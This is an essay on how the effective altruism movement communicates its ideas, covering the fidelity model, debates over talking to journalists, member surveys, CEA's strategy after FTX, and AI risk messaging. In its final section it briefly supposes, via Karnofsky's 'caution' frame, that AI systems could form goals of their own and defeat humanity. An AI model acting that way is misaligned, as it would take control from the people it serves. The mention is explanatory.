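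Chatbots also pass on ideas when they retell what other people have written. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) reports that when AI models repeatedly passed on a 195-word text, two-thirds of the details the researchers tracked were gone within 20 rounds, and the text eventually shrank to about 50 words. Places, organisations and key figures survived, while hedges, quotations and qualifiers quickly disappeared, much as they did when people recorded voice messages. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) found attractors in chains of AI models too, with texts drifting towards particular levels of properties such as positivity and difficulty.

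Instructions affect how accurately machines pass on information, as the on-screen reminder did with people. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models translated a text repeatedly, and tighter instructions and less random output reduced the distortion but didn't eliminate it. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) revisits an experiment in which AI agents had passed a rumour along a chain with surprising accuracy. The original researchers had told the agents to be accurate, and without that instruction the meaning drifted significantly faster. Asking a chatbot to keep the qualifications in an argument will therefore probably help preserve them.

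Most newspaper readers would never have such a conversation with a chatbot. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments averaged seven exchanges when they could have stopped after two, but they had signed up for a paid study. The researchers doubt that many people would keep up such demanding discussions in ordinary life. Someone who has never heard of effective altruism also has no reason to ask a chatbot about it, so they will usually have to come across it first in a headline, a post or a friend's remark.

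## Whether a simplified version is worse than a small audience

Suppose a conference teaches effective altruism accurately to 100 people, and a newspaper article gives a simplified version to 10,000. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If each attendee does 1 unit of good on average, the conference produces 100 units, and the article matches it if readers average 0.01 units each. This could happen if 100 readers each did as much good as an attendee and the other 9,900 forgot the article and did none.

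Some readers may also do harm. Suppose that 300 readers switch to a better charity and each does half a unit of good, for a total of 150 units. But another 500 come away disliking effective altruism, and each does 0.1 units of harm by putting off friends or ignoring a better introduction later. The article's net value falls to 100 units, the same as the conference's. If 1,500 readers react that way, the article does no good overall, and if more do, it would have been better not to publish it.

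An article worth 40 units would therefore be worse than the conference but better than silence. A movement should avoid such articles only if their average value is below zero or they take time that would achieve more elsewhere. An interview takes an afternoon while a conference takes months, so the article might do more good per hour even if it does less in total. Organisations can also do both. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again* reports that participation grew by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025 at every level of engagement, against a target of 7.5 to 10 per cent, without lowering the quality of its programmes. That suggests reach and depth needn't compete at the movement's present size, although attendance figures don't show how well people understood the ideas.

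### The animal movement as a test case

In *Revisiting EA's media policy* (December 2022), a forum member writing as Arepo objected that CEA had relied for years on an argument with no data beyond some general anecdotes. Arepo thought it very unclear whether a few people doing almost exactly what the movement wanted would achieve more than many people doing something a bit like it, and called for research into how other groups had fared when they faced the same choice.

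Arepo's example was the animal movement. Peter Singer argued for animal welfare and advocated veganism. The animal rights movement that followed holds a philosophically different view, and "reducetarians" and "flexitarians", who eat less meat without giving it up, follow a weaker version of the diet. The fidelity model would count the animal rights view as an altered idea and the weaker diet as a diluted one. Arepo's impression was that both had nevertheless been very good for animals, but it had no more data behind it than Vaughan's.

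Animal rights is a poor example of what worried Vaughan, because the idea changed through disagreement rather than because a short message had left something out. Philosophers such as Tom Regan knew Singer's argument well and rejected part of it, because they thought that animals have rights which nobody may override for the sake of other benefits. The case shows that an altered idea can do good, but it is weak evidence about the effects of newspaper articles.

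Appeals to eat less meat are a closer parallel, and researchers have tested them. In *Cut back or give it up?*, Sparkman, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people to read a one-page opinion article urging them to eat less meat, stop eating it, or walk more. According to Faunalytics' *Meeting Meat Eaters Halfway*, both articles about meat made people more likely to say they would cut back, but after five months only those who had been asked to eat less meat still intended to. One of the researchers, Brian Kateman, co-founded the Reducetarian Foundation, so he had an interest in the result.

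In the experiment *“Reduce” Or “Go Veg”?*, Faunalytics, which does research for animal advocates, measured what people bought after watching a video about plant-based eating. The video encouraged them either to eat less meat or to become vegetarian, and they could then take a pledge. After the reduction video, 25.8 per cent ordered a meatless meal, compared with 18.9 per cent after the vegetarian one, a marginally significant difference. Almost four times as many people were willing to pledge to cut down on meat as to give it up entirely.

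If four times as many people make the smaller change, it has to achieve only a quarter as much per person to match the larger one. Cutting out a third of their meat would be enough, provided that both groups keep their promises equally well. But people may not keep such promises at all. *Effectiveness of a theory informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* reports that a film substantially increased people's intentions to eat less meat without changing what they ate, and concludes that some earlier studies may have overestimated such effects.

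The experiments give Arepo some support, but they compare two clear requests that advocates had written carefully, neither of which was a garbled version of the other. Skipping a hamburger also helps to reduce demand for meat whatever the eater thinks of Singer, while a career in research depends more on understanding the ideas behind it. And no one can test whether the last fifty years without flexitarians would have produced more vegans or just more meat eaters.

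### When a rough idea is enough

*Discussing EA with Non-EA People*, written by a schoolteacher in 2020, argued for spreading selected ideas outside effective altruism, citing the animal movement's success with meat eaters. The teacher wanted to choose ideas that people were unlikely to misinterpret or misuse. This approach is less ambitious than teaching all of effective altruism, but more careful than welcoming any publicity.

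A further argument, which a member of the movement's forum once set out without endorsing, is that a rough version is better than the full one. Suppose the rough version is a single instruction to think a little about how your money and time could do the most good, and do some research. If most of the benefit comes from avoiding obviously bad choices, people who follow this instruction get most of the value without years of argument about whether AI matters more than government reform. The rough version would also spread faster and put fewer people off.

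The usual reply is that the best options are far better than the good ones. If the value of charities follows a lognormal distribution, a few do many times as much good as the typical one. For example, if the median charity does 1 unit of good per dollar and the charity at the 80th percentile does 2.3, the one at the 99th percentile does about 10.2. A donor whose rough thought moves them from the median to the 80th percentile then gains 1.3 units per dollar, while one whose careful thought moves them to the 99th gains 9.2, about seven times as much.

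That is a large difference, but a newspaper can easily reach more than seven times as many people as a conference, and the important figure is how many of them act. The comparison also assumes that people must understand the reasoning to find the best charity, when they could follow a good recommendation. "Give to a charity that GiveWell recommends" contains almost none of effective altruism's nuance but may still direct a donor to one of the best charities for saving lives. The advice works because GiveWell has done the thinking, and it stays up to date if donors check the list again. Someone choosing a research question has no equivalent list.

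This may be why Vaughan later accepted an exception. In 2020 Ayuda Efectiva, a new charity that helps people in Spain donate effectively, said it had hired a public relations agency from the start. Its founder knew of the movement's reluctance about mass media, but thought the risk of misrepresentation was lower for effective giving, and that some coverage was often better than none for a new organisation. An anonymous commenter agreed, and raised risk assessment as something "I didn't discuss in the article on fidelity", which identifies the commenter as Vaughan. Vaughan wrote that all ideas can be misunderstood, but some misunderstandings do less harm than others. Effective giving seemed fairly low-risk because it was close to ideas people already had, and because earlier attempts to spread it had caused no particular problems.

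When Vaughan asked for counterexamples, a reader could think of only one. It came from a conversation rather than the media and had probably affected a single person's donations.

Sebastian Schwiecker's experience in Germany and Switzerland supports the same conclusion. Schwiecker founded Effektiv Spenden, which also promotes effective giving, and spoke to 20 to 30 journalists over three years, turning none down. In the comments on *Revisiting EA's media policy*, Schwiecker described every experience as positive, including three television features. But most of the coverage was about helping people alive today, which Schwiecker thought might be easier to explain and less controversial than the movement's other concerns, and few people in either country had heard of effective altruism.

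Under the original model, a communicator asks how much of an idea a channel will lose. Vaughan's concession means they also have to ask how much damage the loss will do. A misunderstanding about malaria nets might send a donation to a slightly worse charity, while one about replaceability might lead someone to take a harmful job. Being close to ordinary opinion makes effective giving safer to spread but also easier to dilute, because people can agree with it and carry on giving as before.

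### Who decides what the original is

An idea can be spread faithfully only if it has an original version, and Arepo doubted that effective altruism has one. Many members describe effective altruism as a question, roughly "How can I do the most good?", rather than a set of answers. On that view, people who hear the question on the radio and reach an unexpected answer haven't necessarily got anything wrong. Arepo therefore criticized the fidelity model for relying on a "Platonic ideal" of effective altruism.

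Arepo also doubted that the core idea was very nuanced. People who condemned it in public didn't seem to have the facts wrong. They either felt differently about it or disliked how members put it into practice. Arepo thought members were too quick to assume that anyone who rejected an idea had failed to understand it. If the movement kept its reasoning from the public, about eight billion people would have no chance to improve that reasoning.

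The best reply is that people can misunderstand a question too. "Which of the causes I care about has an efficient charity?" sounds similar to the movement's question, but it allows people to start with a favourite cause. Berg (2018), in *Effective Altruism*, argues that letting members give in whatever way best promotes their own values would be inconsistent with what the movement is. In *Defining Effective Altruism*, MacAskill hoped that his precise definition would help guard against "future dilution or drift". The definition requires people to use evidence and careful reasoning, count everyone's welfare equally, and prefer doing more good to doing less, though it doesn't tell them which cause to support. James Fodor went further in a 2019 post and called effective altruism an ideology and not just a question.

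So the method can serve as the original, and "Join Wall Street. Save the world." misrepresents it by turning a question into an answer. But this makes the fidelity model less restrictive. If accurate communication means conveying the method, a communicator can leave out AI, malaria nets and earning to give without losing the essential part. The definition of the method also fits easily into a newspaper article, although learning to apply it well takes much longer.

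A more serious objection concerns what the movement chose to tell people. Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, spent four years reading the movement's online discussions without taking part, and analysed 4,836 documents. Her 2023 paper, *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, argues that from the beginning the movement spoke to the public about global poverty, while its leaders and committed members were more concerned with AI risk, human extinction and what they later called longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be a priority.

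According to Gleiberman, vague phrases such as "doing good" let the movement express both messages in the same words. The public took impartiality to mean caring about people however far away they live, while committed members took it to mean mainly caring about people however far in the future they live. The public learned that an open-minded donor would fund work against malaria rather than cancer research, but insiders learned that such a donor might choose preventing extinction over both. Gleiberman calls this a "credibility bridge" because newcomers who trusted the movement on poverty could then be led step by step to more controversial conclusions.

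Nick Beckstead, who co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, told journalists about giving to the distant poor while he was writing a doctoral thesis on the far future. Jonas Vollmer said in 2018 that a fundraising organisation he had helped to run gave priority to long-term causes but found it much easier to raise money for poverty charities.

If Gleiberman is right, CEA's complaint about the press was partly misplaced. A journalist who described effective altruism as a movement against global poverty may have reported the public message accurately, and a longer interview would only have repeated that message in more detail. None of Vaughan's four components would reveal the problem, because all four are based on the assumption that the communicator is trying to convey the whole idea.

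The movement's defenders can reply that none of this was secret. Gleiberman's evidence comes from public websites, and he describes the agenda as "hidden in plain sight". In 2012 MacAskill wrote openly that new members tended to begin with poverty or animal suffering and were often persuaded later to care about existential risk. Gleiberman also quotes several leaders trying to correct the public's impression. Teachers often begin with a familiar example, and cost-effectiveness is easier to explain with malaria nets than with AI. Gleiberman accepts that the people involved sincerely believed they were doing good.

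The poverty message was also accurate for many members, since poverty was still their top cause in 2015. The most engaged members give AI risk a higher priority than others do, but such a difference could arise without anyone planning it.

Gleiberman therefore has stronger evidence for two messages than for a coordinated plan. Vollmer's remark shows that at least one organisation chose its public message for its appeal, and others may have done the same without thinking of it as a strategy. A newcomer who knew only the public message would have been equally surprised by the other priorities whether or not there was a plan. Publishing those priorities on a forum that few outsiders read did little to prevent this.

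### Where members and detractors come from

Benjamin Todd defended a smaller media presence in a comment on *Revisiting EA's media policy*. Most surveys he had seen suggested that only about 5 per cent of members came to effective altruism through the media, although the media was how most people had heard of it. Coverage therefore produced few members but perhaps most of the movement's "haters". Todd suggested that a low profile might bring the movement 95 per cent of the recruits with only 20 per cent of the haters.

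The movement's own 2024 survey broadly supports the first half of this argument. Asked where they first heard of effective altruism, 17.9 per cent of respondents named a personal contact, 15.8 per cent named 80,000 Hours, and 12.7 per cent named a book, article or blog post. The figures in *EA Survey 2022* were 22.6, 13.5 and 13.1 per cent. Of the 220 people in 2024 who gave details of the book, article or blog post, 65 named an article, which implies that about 4 per cent of all respondents began with one. The most frequently named article was Singer's philosophy paper *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*. Podcasts can also bring in many people. Of the 136 respondents who first heard of the movement from a podcast, about half named Sam Harris's.

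Personal contact also seems to matter later. In a separate survey question, respondents could choose several things that had been important in helping them get involved.

| Important for getting involved | Highly engaged (%) | Less engaged (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 80,000 Hours | 62.1 | 55.8 |
| Personal contact | 60.9 | 26.5 |
| Local or university group | 40.5 | 19.0 |
| Book | 36.1 | 18.3 |
| GiveWell | 30.9 | 38.2 |
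| EA Global conference | 24.9 | 3.3 |
| Podcast | 22.8 | 16.5 |

This is weaker evidence for in-depth engagement than it first appears, because the gap for EA Global is partly circular. The researchers gave attending an EA Global conference as an example of considerable engagement, so people who had attended one were more likely to count themselves as highly engaged. Committed people also seek out conferences and make friends in the movement. First contact through a short format doesn't rule out deep involvement later. TED talks introduced few people, but they introduced a larger share of highly engaged respondents (3.3 per cent) than of the others (1.8 per cent).

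The survey also leaves out most of the people who matter to this argument, because respondents usually heard about the survey from the movement itself. The researchers emailed 29 per cent of respondents directly, and another 18.5 per cent came through 80,000 Hours. Someone who read an article in 2015, has given to a malaria charity ever since and never joined anything would probably not have taken part. The survey therefore can't measure how much good a simplified message did among people outside the movement.

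There is less evidence for the second half of Todd's argument. *Pulse 2024*, a survey of American adults, found that among those who clearly knew what effective altruism was, 51 per cent viewed it positively and 38 per cent negatively. With a looser test of knowledge, the figures were 70 and 22 per cent. Both results come from a small share of the people surveyed. Rethink Priorities' *Wave 2 of Pulse*, conducted in early 2025, found that 12 per cent of about 5,600 adults claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but estimated that only 1 to 2 per cent, or about 56 to 112 people, really had.

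Even 1 per cent of American adults is more than two and a half million people. If 38 per cent of them disapprove, the movement has about a million detractors in the United States, many times its worldwide membership. It would also have more than a million people who approve of it, most of whom have never joined. Neither survey shows how many of the detractors got their opinion from the media, so Todd's "perhaps" is still necessary.

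Arepo replied that Todd's reasoning would count against nearly all advertising. Most people who see an advertisement are indifferent or annoyed, but companies pay for it because it reaches the few who buy. People also find it hard to report how advertising influenced them. Hardly anyone remembers buying a Coca-Cola because of a particular advertisement, and someone who half-noticed an article about effective altruism may later say in a survey that they heard of the movement from a friend.

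This is a good reason not to treat 5 per cent as the media's whole contribution. But unnoticed influence can be bad as well as good, and a person who declines a friend's invitation because of a half-remembered headline won't appear in a survey of members. An organiser could learn more by arranging newspaper coverage or advertisements in some randomly chosen cities and comparing how many people there and in other cities later donated, joined a group or turned down an invitation.

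Arepo also asked Todd whether detractors had ever impeded the movement's work, other than by producing bad publicity. The answer greatly affects whether media coverage is worthwhile. If 500 of a hypothetical movement's 10,000 members came through coverage that also created 8,000 detractors, the coverage would still have been worthwhile unless the average detractor did more than a sixteenth as much harm as a member does good. Most people who dislike a movement probably do nothing, but a few legislators or major donors among them could easily do more harm than the 500 members do good.

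## Whether staying quiet protects the message

Comparing media coverage with silence makes sense only if a movement can choose silence. Vaughan's case for avoiding low-fidelity channels also depends on having that choice, but journalists, critics and strangers on social media can all describe effective altruism without consulting its members.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that journalists will write 10 bad articles about a movement this year whatever its members do. Another 20 articles will appear only if members agree to interviews, and 5 of those will be bad too. If members agree, the public gets 30 articles, 15 of them bad, rather than just the 10 bad ones. Refusing therefore cuts the number of bad articles by a third, so someone who comes across articles by chance is less likely to see a bad one, but someone who goes looking for information will find only bad ones.

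Interviews might also improve articles that would have been published anyway. If interviewing members would have corrected 6 of the original 10 bad articles, then refusing interviews leaves more bad articles (10) than giving them (9).

### Who speaks when members don't

Arepo argued in *Revisiting EA's media policy* that CEA's caution had left critics to supply much of the coverage. Members might take CEA's advice to avoid journalists, but critics had no reason to. Arepo also thought journalists tend to be kinder to people who are kind to them.

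As evidence, Arepo described meeting a stranger at a board games event who knew effective altruism only as "the child abuse thing", apparently from a former member's allegations, most of which Arepo believed to be unjustified. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, most replies to MacAskill's tweets condemning its founder angrily criticized the movement for associating with crypto billionaires and ignored its other work.

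Neither example shows that silence caused the problem. People would have repeated the allegations and written about FTX no matter how often CEA spoke to newspapers. At most, more coverage would have given the stranger something else to remember.

Longtermism is a better example. In July 2022, someone on the movement's forum pointed out that the top Google result for the word was a hostile article by Émile Torres, a prominent critic. Anyone who looked the term up would probably have seen the criticism first. Todd generally defended keeping a low profile, but he thought it a "big shame" that more favourable coverage of longtermism hadn't appeared a year or two earlier, and that Torres had more influence over the discussion as a result.

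CEA couldn't make the whole movement stay quiet. Todd pointed out that GiveWell, 80,000 Hours and other large organisations had their own outreach staff and made their own decisions. A CEA employee, speaking personally, said that members didn't have to follow its media policy. Arepo thought CEA had more power than that, because it ran the forum and the main conferences and had funded individuals. Arepo had also heard of an organisation that was refused money partly for being too accommodating to the media, but didn't name it. CEA's advice to be careful probably most affected people who were already careful, and they may also have been among the best at explaining the ideas.

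### An official voice

Two weeks after Arepo's post, an EA Forum member writing as Alishaandomeda made a narrower objection in "Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong" (17 December 2022). Alishaandomeda had advised politicians on social media and trained more than 500 activists to use it. She or he accepted the fidelity model, agreed that the movement should communicate mainly through conversations, books and podcasts, and sympathised with the caution about mass media. The objection was only to the conclusion that organisations should stay off social media.

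Alishaandomeda compared the problem to meeting someone who has already heard about you from a friend. They know an "almost you", which may be too flattering or may leave out something important. If that version is bad enough, they won't try to get to know you. The same happens to ideas on social media, where people borrow a trusted source's arguments to support their own and drop the qualifications. A movement can't stop them, but it can publish its own version and explain itself when people misunderstand it.

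When a reader asked how official accounts should behave, Alishaandomeda suggested running several with different purposes. One might share accessible research on giving and stay out of arguments. Individuals are often better than central organisations at answering critics, and an organisation can respond by restating its position in plain language.

This advice comes from experience, and the post doesn't measure whether it works. An accurate official post may also reach far fewer people than a misleading one that annoys people. But the argument corrects an easy misuse of Vaughan's ranking, which is to compare a short post from CEA with a book. The post would do worse on breadth and depth, but without it, people scrolling through a feed would probably see somebody else's short post instead of the book.

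### The Economist at the EA Hotel

Arepo's most detailed example was an Economist journalist's 2018 visit to the EA Hotel in Blackpool, where people could live for free while they worked on projects meant to do good. In Arepo's account, the journalist was excited about the hotel and Arepo invited him to see it. A friend then told Arepo about CEA's policy and strongly urged the hotel not to engage with the journalist, so it withdrew the invitation. He came anyway, and the hotel turned him away at the door. His article reported that no resident was keen to talk, and ended with a neighbouring hotelier's complaint about noise. Arepo thought this ending had replaced a proper look at what the residents were doing.

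The friend, Holly Morgan, called this a warped summary that unfairly blamed CEA. She was running three retreats at the hotel and was close to exhaustion. The owner was away, the hotel was full, and as far as she knew, nobody had invited the journalist, so there was no invitation to withdraw. Her caution came partly from CEA's guidance, but also from her own and her friends' experiences with journalists. She also worried that advertising free accommodation in a national magazine would attract freeloaders, and that rejected applicants might threaten legal action.

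She politely told the journalist that the hotel couldn't receive visitors and gave him the owner's address so they could arrange an interview. She also offered to put the owner in touch with another Economist journalist, who had already written about effective altruism and seemed more sympathetic. Three days later the first journalist said he was coming. When she repeated that he couldn't visit, he replied that he was already on his way and that his editor wanted the piece that week. After the hotel turned him away, he knocked on doors nearby. The owner eventually spoke to him off the record, but the journalist wouldn't show the owner a draft.

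Arepo amended the post to say that Morgan's advice had come mostly from her own experience, and apologised for adding to her work. Arepo still remembered the journalist as enthusiastic on the phone and thought the story counted against avoiding the press. Todd drew the opposite lesson, thinking that the mistake was to welcome the visit and that a journalist who turned up after a refusal might well have written something worse. Arepo replied that the journalist may have had a deadline and an editor expecting an interview. Morgan wasn't sure she had made the right decision.

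The article appeared despite the hotel's refusal, which counts against the idea that silence keeps a story from appearing. But it is hard to call the result a distortion of effective altruism. The residents really hadn't wanted to talk, and the noise was real too, since Morgan had been leading evening activities and wrote cards to local hotels to apologise. The hotel lost a chance to have its work explained, which is a different harm from having it explained badly.

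### What happened to people who talked

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, commented on Arepo's post that "don't talk to journalists" was a healthy norm, like not smoking. He said almost everyone he knew who had given an interview about something close to the community in the previous ten years had regretted it. He said journalists had twisted their words and given them no way to object. He didn't want only approved leaders to speak to journalists, but he thought anyone who did should expect to get hurt unless they put a lot of effort into it.

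Schwiecker's 20 to 30 conversations with journalists in Germany and Switzerland went well, even though Schwiecker never asked to speak off the record. Schwiecker usually asked to see a draft to check the facts, but didn't insist. The coverage included radio discussions with critics. Schwiecker wasn't happy with every word but was fairly sure that every item did more good than harm, and acknowledged that this might be due to luck or talent.

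These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Schwiecker mostly had the easier subject of helping people alive today. Another commenter suspected that Habryka's acquaintances were largely in the San Francisco Bay Area, where reporters might come looking for a stranger story. Habryka acknowledged that he might have heard more about the bad cases than the good ones. Location doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because Dawn Drescher had a bad experience in Berlin. A journalist attended probably two meetings there, seemed sincerely interested, and then wrote an article that mocked everyone. Drescher stopped talking to journalists after that, although an earlier one had covered the movement well and later become involved in it.

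The person interviewed may also be a poor judge of the damage. In 2014 or 2015, several members in Seattle spoke at length to a journalist who was said to be writing about young philanthropists. The article turned out to be a complaint that young people cared about poverty abroad instead of the opera. One of the members, Elizabeth, had said that opera outreach wasn't more important than malaria nets, and she thought the quotation made her sound stupid. Two readers disagreed. One thought potential members would find the article neutral or favourable, and the other thought Elizabeth's remarks might lead someone interested in effective giving to look up the movement.

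Devin Kalish argued that giving an interview may well be imprudent for the person who gives it, because journalists often misrepresent people and attention can bring controversy, but that it is not necessarily bad for the movement. In Kalish's experience, the articles that described effective altruism best tended to quote its members, and the worst generally contained no interviews. A member might therefore reasonably refuse an interview even though accepting it would be better for the movement.

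Kalish's observation doesn't prove that interviews improve articles. A reporter who has already decided to write an attack may not ask for one, and members may turn down reporters who seem hostile. John Maxwell suggested, half seriously, that members should decide every interview request by tossing a coin. The results would show whether accepting makes an article more likely to appear and whether it makes the article more accurate, the two unknowns in the invented example of the 30 articles. But at Schwiecker's rate of 7 to 10 journalists a year, one organisation would need 10 to 14 years to collect 100 requests, and by then the media would have changed.

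### The summer of 2022

Todd understood that CEA had kept media engagement to a minimum from about 2017 to 2019 and had become much more favourable to it from 2020. *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about threats to humanity's survival, had a publicity campaign that year, and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which argues for longtermism, had a bigger one in 2022. Arepo doubted that the change went beyond the books. Apart from those campaigns, Arepo saw only a cycle in the coverage that 80,000 Hours lists on its website, with peaks in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2021.

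MacAskill's campaign combined an extensive podcast tour with interviews and articles in major newspapers. The organisations behind it hoped to remedy a lack of accurate public descriptions of longtermism, so they had already accepted at least part of the argument that Arepo would make in December. CEA also hired its first head of communications, Shakeel Hashim, a news editor at The Economist, who started in September. His job covered the whole movement, because nobody had been in charge of its communications, although people in several organisations had wanted them to go well.

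FTX filed for bankruptcy about ten weeks after the book came out in Britain. Todd thought the publicity had made the following months worse, because effective altruism was fresh in journalists' minds. He expected that less coverage in the summer would have meant fewer negative articles in the winter, and he was tempted to conclude that less media was better.

Arepo thought the same events supported the opposite view. The summer campaign was highly unusual, so many journalists knew effective altruism only through MacAskill's book and then FTX. If they had been reading articles about many parts of the movement for years, some good and some bad, the link with FTX would have been one story among many.

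Both could be right, because Todd was comparing 2022 with a quieter version of that year, while Arepo was comparing it with a decade of steadier coverage. A short, intense campaign may be worse than either alternative, since it draws news coverage to a movement that people still don't know well. The campaign may also have mattered little, since Bankman-Fried had talked publicly about earning to give, and reporters investigating the collapse would have found the connection without MacAskill's help.

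Arepo had raised another weakness of the campaign in the original post. Arepo counted three major publicity drives in the movement's history, for Giving What We Can, *Doing Good Better* and *What We Owe the Future*, and all three had focused attention on Ord or MacAskill. Arepo added that Bankman-Fried was one of the few other members the movement encouraged to speak to the media. A movement with only a few spokespeople will make fewer small mistakes, but a scandal involving any one of them will damage everyone in it.

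Todd agreed that this was a serious risk but didn't think CEA had caused it. He said that CEA, 80,000 Hours and MacAskill had tried to find more public figures, but that the job was unpleasant and difficult, and few people had a story as good as Ord's. Arepo thought that plenty of the thousands of other active members must have stories at least as interesting, and that speaking to the press didn't always have to be a job.

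### CEA after FTX

In mid-2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism's head of communications reported that polls showed no fall in the public's opinion of effective altruism because of FTX. Opinion might have fallen among people who had heard of both, a group that probably included journalists and politicians. Public polls could also miss a loss of confidence among potential staff. When CEA was hiring for communications jobs in 2025, the perceived damage from FTX made some candidates nervous. One applicant to CEA said she had previously avoided anything that would put effective altruism on her CV.

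CEA decided against another press campaign like that of summer 2022 because articles might dwell on FTX and remind people of effective altruism just before Bankman-Fried's trial in autumn 2023 brought more bad coverage. CEA was also looking for a new director and wasn't sure what it wanted the movement to be. So it planned to explain effective altruism on its own channels, presenting it as something like a university, a place for research and intellectual exploration with practical results. This was close to what Alishaandomeda had recommended. CEA avoided newspapers more because of timing than because of concerns about nuance, and it didn't rule out seeking attention later.

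Two years later, CEA's leaders had come to share Arepo's view of the past. In *Stewardship*, CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026, Robinson and Howie (2025) wrote that the community, including CEA, had under-invested in external communications. By failing to defend themselves, they said, "we've let critics define us". Zachary Robinson is CEA's chief executive and Oscar Howie its chief of staff, so their admission is important, but they offer no comparison to support it. They also write that few people know much about effective altruism and suggest that opinions of it are therefore not fixed. If so, critics have defined the movement only for the small number of people who follow it, though some of those people may be influential.

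CEA found it hard to act on the new strategy. It began 2025 with one full-time communications employee, aimed for seven and finished with three, after five people joined and three left. It redesigned the movement's main website, gained 15 per cent more social media followers and published short profiles of members. It also advised a charity for farmed shrimp on an appearance on The Daily Show, but limited its work with spokespeople because coordinating them took too much time. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism (2026), these efforts hadn't yet led to important results outside the community. The movement's public image seemed to have stabilised, but CEA didn't claim much of the credit.

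### Growth without the newspapers

Engagement with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes nevertheless grew by 20 to 25 per cent that year. The Centre counted about 58,000 people exploring effective altruism, up from 47,000; 10,000 actively involved, up from 8,000; and 4,900 committing themselves to substantial action, up from 3,900.

| People taking part | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Website visitors who viewed at least three pages | 31,000 | 40,208 |
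| Newsletter subscribers who clicked on a link | 12,354 | 14,535 |
| Attendees at online events | 1,230 | 2,630 |
| Attendees at EA Summits | 409 | 1,095 |
| Attendees at EA Global | 2,294 | 2,943 |
| Graduates of online courses | 561 | 769 |

CEA mostly expanded programmes it already had and added similar ones. It ran nine EA Summits instead of three, moved one of its large conferences to New York, sent more emails inviting people to apply, and started a four-day online careers course. None of this was mass outreach through the press. The website is the least certain case, because some of the about 9,200 additional readers who viewed several pages may have come after seeing something in the media.

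CEA's operating costs were $21.8 million, 7 per cent more than in 2024. Most of the increase came from taking over EA Funds, which makes grants, and an office building in Oxford. Without them, costs rose 0.4 per cent to $20.5 million. But spending on reaching people at the earliest stage rose by between 24 and 59 per cent, depending on how CEA classified its communications spending, and much of that went on improving the movement's image.

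So CEA could grow without newspapers, at least for a year. That fits Todd's belief that the media bring in only a small share of members. Some of the growth may have been a recovery, since participation had fallen moderately in 2023 and 2024 and the memory of FTX was fading. The figures count only people who took part, so they don't measure what everyone else had heard about effective altruism.

### Does CEA still believe in the model?

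In April 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism's website still listed the fidelity model among its models of community building, with the advice that prioritising fidelity "pulls away from spreading ideas through mass media". The page is undated and may be old. Neither CEA's 2025 strategy nor its report on the strategy's first year mentions fidelity. For 2026 CEA planned to pitch stories to the media, develop spokespeople and look for "breakthrough media moments". It was also preparing for *The Altruists*, a Netflix series about FTX, which it expected that year.

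CEA seems to have kept the model's concern about nuance but given up the conclusion that it should mostly avoid the media. It promised not to "dilute EA ideas to increase participation" and warned that growing too fast could weaken the community's culture and standards of reasoning.

Others in the movement think it is still too quiet. Bella (2025), in *Bella's Quick takes*, complained that effective altruists were trying to win an "attention arms race" without taking part. Bella said the movement had formed its habits in the early 2010s and people now found ideas elsewhere. DiResta, Kleinfeld and Treadwell make a similar point about American institutions in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Organisations learned to place opinion articles and book their leaders on television, but most Americans now form their opinions through social media, podcasts, newsletters and messaging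 apps. Advice about when to talk to a journalist therefore covers a shrinking share of the ways people form their opinions.

One reply to Bella suggested that the fidelity model was a reason for the movement's reluctance. Another said that short videos needn't sacrifice fidelity if they lead people to longer material, as Bowerman had once expected articles to lead people to meetings. Yarrow Bouchard doubted that many viewers would go on to the longer material. She had noticed sketch comedians with large followings on TikTok who could get hardly anyone to watch them on YouTube, and she thought well-made long videos were a better investment, although the best could take a year to produce. The movement had little evidence to settle this. Amplify, which works on marketing for the movement, had collected stories of people who first saw an advertisement and later took significant action, and was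 running small tests to compare the long-term results of advertising on LinkedIn and on Meta's platforms.

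## How the argument was applied to AI risk

In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought that existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, was harder to publicise than poverty because there was less visible evidence that work on it helped. People could see that malaria nets worked, but attention to existential risk was "substantially limited by a lack of credible direct work". Cotton-Barratt therefore suggested that one of the best ways to attract supporters was to do research that clearly helped and then explain it, even if other research would achieve more in the short term.

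A better channel for explaining AI risk doesn't settle what people should do about it. A guest on a three-hour podcast can explain the risk perfectly and still have no good answer when the host asks what anyone should do. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and ran GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, had this difficulty with a series of essays on his blog, Cold Takes, which argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. He ended the series with *Call to vigilance* (2021) instead of the usual call to action, because it was unclear which actions would help and which would do harm.

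### The friend who hears half the argument

In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, published in January 2023, Karnofsky asked readers to talk about AI risk and warned them how this could go wrong.

Suppose you want a friend to care about AI risk. You plan to argue that AI could become extremely powerful within our lifetimes, and that building it too quickly or carelessly could be dangerous. You start with the power of AI, because your friend won't care about the danger otherwise. But the claim about power is also easier to understand. Your friend accepts it, misses the claim about danger, and decides that the people or countries they like must build powerful AI first. They then help build it as fast as possible.

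This is partial uptake, which means accepting one part of a linked argument without the parts that change its practical conclusion. What your friend now believes about AI's power isn't wrong, and hurrying is a fairly sensible response to it, but the missing claim would have reversed that conclusion.

Karnofsky described your friend as having chosen the "competition" frame over the "caution" frame. People who use the competition frame care most about who leads in AI. If the most powerful AI first appears in one country, its government may make many of the crucial decisions that follow, so they want to speed up AI in less authoritarian countries, or at companies whose leaders they trust. The caution frame treats the race itself as the danger, because AI systems could form goals of their own and defeat humanity, or people could rush to seize power and make their own values permanent. People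 who think this way want governments to cooperate, investors to put less money into AI, and companies to agree on safety standards.

Karnofsky sympathized with both frames but expected people to overrate competition. He was most worried about governments, especially national security officials, whom he saw as preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and much less interested in dangers that threaten every country at once. He wrote that he had seen "multiple significant instances" of something like the friend's story, but felt he shouldn't give examples.

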